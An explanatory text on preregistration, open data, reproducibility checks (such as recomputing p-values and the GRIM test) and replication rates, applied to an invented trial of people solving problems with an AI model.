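Researchers can register a plan on AsPredicted, on ResearchBox, in a trial registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, or on the Open Science Framework (OSF). The OSF still accepts registrations but is phasing out projects, which are folders for files. According to the Center for Open Science's *OSF Projects Transition*, nobody has been able to start a new project since 16 November 2026, and existing projects become read-only on 19 February 2027. An OSF registration has a time stamp and can include up to 5 GB of attached files that nobody can replace later, and the OSF keeps a history of any updates. Researchers who fear that a rival will copy their idea can keep a registration private for up to four years. The Center for Open Science warns that uploading a plan to a project folder does not register it.

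For a rating study, the HEDS form can serve as the preregistration. Its first question has an option for forms that are about to be uploaded for that purpose, and Belz and Thomson suggest updating the form afterwards if, say, the number of raters had to change. The completed form is saved only on the researcher's own computer, so it has no independent date until someone uploads it. It also has no section for hypotheses. Researchers should attach these and the stopping rule, and keep the first version with the updated one so that readers can see what changed.

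Departures from the plan are normal. In the psychology reruns, 42 of the 50 preregistered articles departed from their plans, most often in the design or in what the authors reported. The bigger problem is that 17 of the 42 disclosed none of their departures. A useful disclosure gives the original plan, the change, the reason, whether the researchers had seen the data by then, and the result under the original plan:

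> We planned to stop recruiting on 16 March. By then we had assigned only 130 people, so we extended recruitment to 20 March, before anyone had looked at the scores. Of those 130 people, we could analyse 122, and among them the difference was 1.1 problems (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.8). The plan had no rule for people who withdrew. We left out all six, and the supplement shows the result with their unanswered problems counted as wrong.

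### Room for exploration

Many researchers object that registering a plan stops them from following up on what they notice. The statisticians Gelman and Loken wrote of their own projects that "we have learned so much by looking at the data", and that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses in advance. Van Miltenburg and colleagues, who quote them, think the same is true of language technology.

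They reply that a plan only separates predictions from discoveries. Suppose the researchers in the invented trial read the conversations and notice that people who asked the assistant to check their own answer did better than people who asked it for a solution. The researchers can report this finding as exploratory, then register it as the hypothesis of a second study. Gelman and Loken also recommend a preregistered replication when it is feasible to collect more data.

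Researchers could explore one half of their data and test the resulting idea on the other half, but this is often not feasible. In the invented trial, splitting the data leaves 35 people per condition, enough to detect only effects of about 0.67 standard deviations or larger. A team with five radiologists has too few participants to split. Such a team can realistically write a short plan for the main comparison and label all other analyses as exploratory.

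Preregistration also can't stop deliberate cheating. Researchers could register a study they have already run, or register several private versions and reveal only the one that fits their results. Registered reports are harder to abuse because reviewers judge the plan before data collection and the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, so researchers have less reason to want a particular outcome. Van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no language technology journal that offered registered reports in 2021. They also cite Szollosi and colleagues, who argue that preregistration makes research more transparent but doesn't improve the theory behind it.

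### The files another analyst needs

To rerun the invented trial, somebody outside the team would need:

- the 1,500 rows of data, one for each person and problem, with a code number in place of the person's name
- a codebook that explains every column and value
- a column that marks the ten people missing from the analysis, with the reason for each
- the code for every step from the raw answers to the published figures
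- the versions of R and of any added packages
- the study materials, including the ten problems, the answer key and screenshots
- the conversations with the assistant, its system prompt and its version.

The analyst installs R 4.5.2, checks the typed answers against the key, and removes the six people who withdrew and the four the researchers excluded. The remaining 140 scores reproduce the published averages and t-test result. The analyst then uses the conversations to confirm how many of the assistant's wrong replies people accepted.

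| If this is missing | Where the rerun stops |
|---|---|
| Participant-level data | Before it starts |
| Codebook | At the first column, if nobody can tell whether "1" means with or without the assistant |
| Marks for exclusions | At 144 people. There are about 6.5 million ways to drop two from each condition |
| Analysis code | At the first mismatch, which could be the analyst's mistake or the researchers' |
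| Software versions | Probably nowhere for a t-test, but a mixed model may give different estimates |
| Study materials | At the marking, and before anyone can recruit new people |
| Conversations | After the main result, at the figures on how people used the assistant |

The psychology reruns show how much the early steps matter. Teams fully reproduced 58.2% of articles when they started from the final dataset, but 28.4% when they started from the raw data. Authors had fully shared their final datasets for about three-quarters of the articles, but their raw data and data-cleaning scripts were each fully shared for fewer than half.

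Clear instructions, usually in a file called a README, also seem to help. Teams fully reproduced 14 of the 16 packages with a clear README, 14 of the 29 with an unclear one and 11 of the 22 with none. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio warn that the groups are small and that authors who write clear instructions may be better organised.

Some teams found packages that seemed to have changed after publication, so researchers should choose a repository that keeps permanent versions. Lakens (2026), in *Which Data Repository Should You Use?*, compares the main repositories now that the OSF is winding down its projects. Zenodo, which the physics laboratory CERN hosts, ranks first for likely longevity and lets researchers link a dataset to its paper. Kelly and colleagues recommend keeping code under version control and giving the exact version's identifier in the paper.

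### Four levels of openness

Kelly and colleagues sort trials by how far outsiders can check them, and want the strength of a causal claim to depend on the level:

1. *Disclosure.* The researchers state whether they preregistered, shared data and so on, and how. "We did not share the conversations" meets this level.
2. *Sharing.* They deposit the plan, data, code and materials where others can get them, and link to them in the paper.
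3. *Verification.* An independent party, such as a journal or an auditor, confirms that the code runs and gives the published results, and that the plan is complete and predates the data.
4. *Repeatability.* Independent teams test whether the result is reproducible, robust and replicable.

The researchers in the invented trial could reach the second level on their own in a few days. The third requires a willing outsider. The fourth depends on someone choosing to repeat the study, and an exact replication would be impossible if the provider withdrew the assistant. Many sound studies will therefore never reach the top level, so not having reached it is weak evidence against a finding. Kelly and colleagues also tie the strength of claims to which tests outsiders have carried out, but readers need to know the results as well. A trial that failed a replication has had more scrutiny than one nobody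 repeated, but its claim is weaker.

### What happened when outsiders checked

Kelly and colleagues base their case for openness partly on four studies that *Nature* published in April 2026, none of which is about AI. Three come from the SCORE programme, which examined papers from 2009 to 2018, and the fourth covers economics and political science.

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises work by Miske and colleagues, who found that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers that teams reran, 74% reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely. These rates were 91% and 77% for papers with shared data and code, but 38% and 11% for papers whose dataset the team had to rebuild from public sources. Sharing may not explain the whole difference, since careful researchers may be more likely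 to share, but a team without the original dataset has many more chances to make mistakes.

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) examined 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code, and reproduced more than 85% of the claims. In further analyses, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of its published size. Kelly and colleagues report that the study also found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles. The share was similar in the psychology reruns, where 17 of 67 reports had problems that could affect the results or their interpretation.

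In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel and 490 co-authors had at least five analysts reanalyse the data from each of 100 studies, using methods the analysts chose themselves. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. The estimates fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in 34% of reanalyses, which is a demanding test, and within 0.2 in 57%.

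In the invented trial, 0.05 standard deviations is a tenth of a problem. If the two people excluded for pasting had each solved nine problems, putting them back would change the estimate by less than that but push the p-value past the 0.005 threshold.

Tyner and colleagues collected new data, usually from samples large enough to be almost certain of detecting an effect of the original size. They found that 55% of the claims replicated, or 49% when each paper was counted once, since some papers contributed several claims. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, less than half its original size. Part of this drop was to be expected, because the team tried to replicate only positive results, some of which had overestimated the effect by chance.

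The invented trial's effect, d = 0.5, is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24, almost the same as the median original effect. If the correlation shrank to 0.10, the assistant would add 0.4 of a problem instead of one, and a second team would need nearly 400 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Nobody seems to have replicated enough AI trials to say whether their effects shrink this much.

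The replication rate depends on how one defines success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) tested methods of judging success in simulations and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. Pooling the two while correcting for bias in the original worked better, and its estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original.

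### Two checks that need only the paper

Readers can catch some errors without the data. For a t-test, they can recompute the p-value in a spreadsheet. The formula =T.DIST.2T(2.96,138) returns 0.0036, which rounds to the invented trial's 0.004. Readers should allow for rounding, because a printed t of 3.0 could be between 2.95 and 3.05, which puts p between 0.0027 and 0.0037. An undeclared one-sided test will also look like an error, because the reported p-value will be half the recomputed one.

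Readers can tell from the degrees of freedom alone which data the researchers tested. If the paper had reported t(1398) instead of t(138), readers would know that the researchers had tested the 1,400 answers and not the 140 scores.

The other check, the GRIM test, shows whether a mean is possible. If 20 people give whole-number ratings, the total must be a whole number. A mean of 3.48 would need a total of 3.48 × 20 = 69.6. The nearest possible totals, 69 and 70, give means of 3.45 and 3.50, so 3.48 is impossible. The test is quite sensitive with 20 ratings because only 20 of every 100 two-decimal values can occur, but it is useless with 100 or more, when every two-decimal value is possible.

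An impossible mean is a reason to write to the authors, and there is often an innocent explanation. They may have miscounted the raters, since 21 ratings can average 3.48 (73/21) but 20 can't. Or each "rating" may be one person's average over four questions. Twenty raters would then give 80 answers, and a total of 278 gives a mean of 3.475, which rounds to 3.48.

### When the data can't be public

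Privacy is the most common obstacle to sharing data. Scores labelled with code numbers instead of names are usually safe to publish, but conversations are riskier because people type their names, employers and health problems into chatbots. Researchers can share the scores openly and deposit the conversations under restricted access. Zenodo, for example, has open, embargoed, restricted and closed settings. Researchers can also publish data derived from each conversation, such as the number of messages and whether the last reply was right, which is enough to recalculate the figures on reliance. Participants must agree to any sharing beforehand, and Kelly and colleagues recommend asking for separate consent to each use of the data.

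Researchers who test a commercial model can release the prompts, settings, dates and saved replies, though not the model itself. These records would remain available if the provider withdrew the model.

Hazardous content is the hardest case. In a trial of whether a chatbot helps people with the steps of making a pathogen, the tasks and conversations could themselves be instructions. Researchers can replace the task names with numbers and publish the scores, but they may need to pool the scores across steps, because a table of scores by step could show where a chatbot helps most. An auditor with clearance could run the code on the full data and publish a statement of which results matched. In the scheme by Kelly and colleagues, verification builds on sharing, so the scheme has no obvious place for a trial that an auditor has verified but nobody can download. For this kind of study, an auditor's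 check is probably more useful than a public deposit with the important parts removed.
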